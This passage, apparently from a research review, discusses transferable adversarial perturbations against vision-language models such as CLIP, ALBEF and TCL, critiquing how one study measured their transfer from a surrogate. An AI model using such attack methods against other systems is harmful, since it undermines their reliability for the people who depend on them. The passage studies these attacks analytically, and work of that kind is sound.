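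More than one explanation may hold, in which case the sizes of the drops would show how much each contributes.

None of these five papers runs this experiment. Yu and colleagues come closest. They build perturbations on pure noise or on the average photograph, then add them to real photographs. These perturbations lost more of their effect on ALBEF and TCL than on a second CLIP model, which suggests that much of their effect depended on the victim model's similarity to the surrogate. But the test covers only retrieval, and the chart appears to scale each perturbation's success by its success on the surrogate, which would hide how strong it was there. Testing plain noise on grounding and captioning would only require running the victim models again on noisy photographs.
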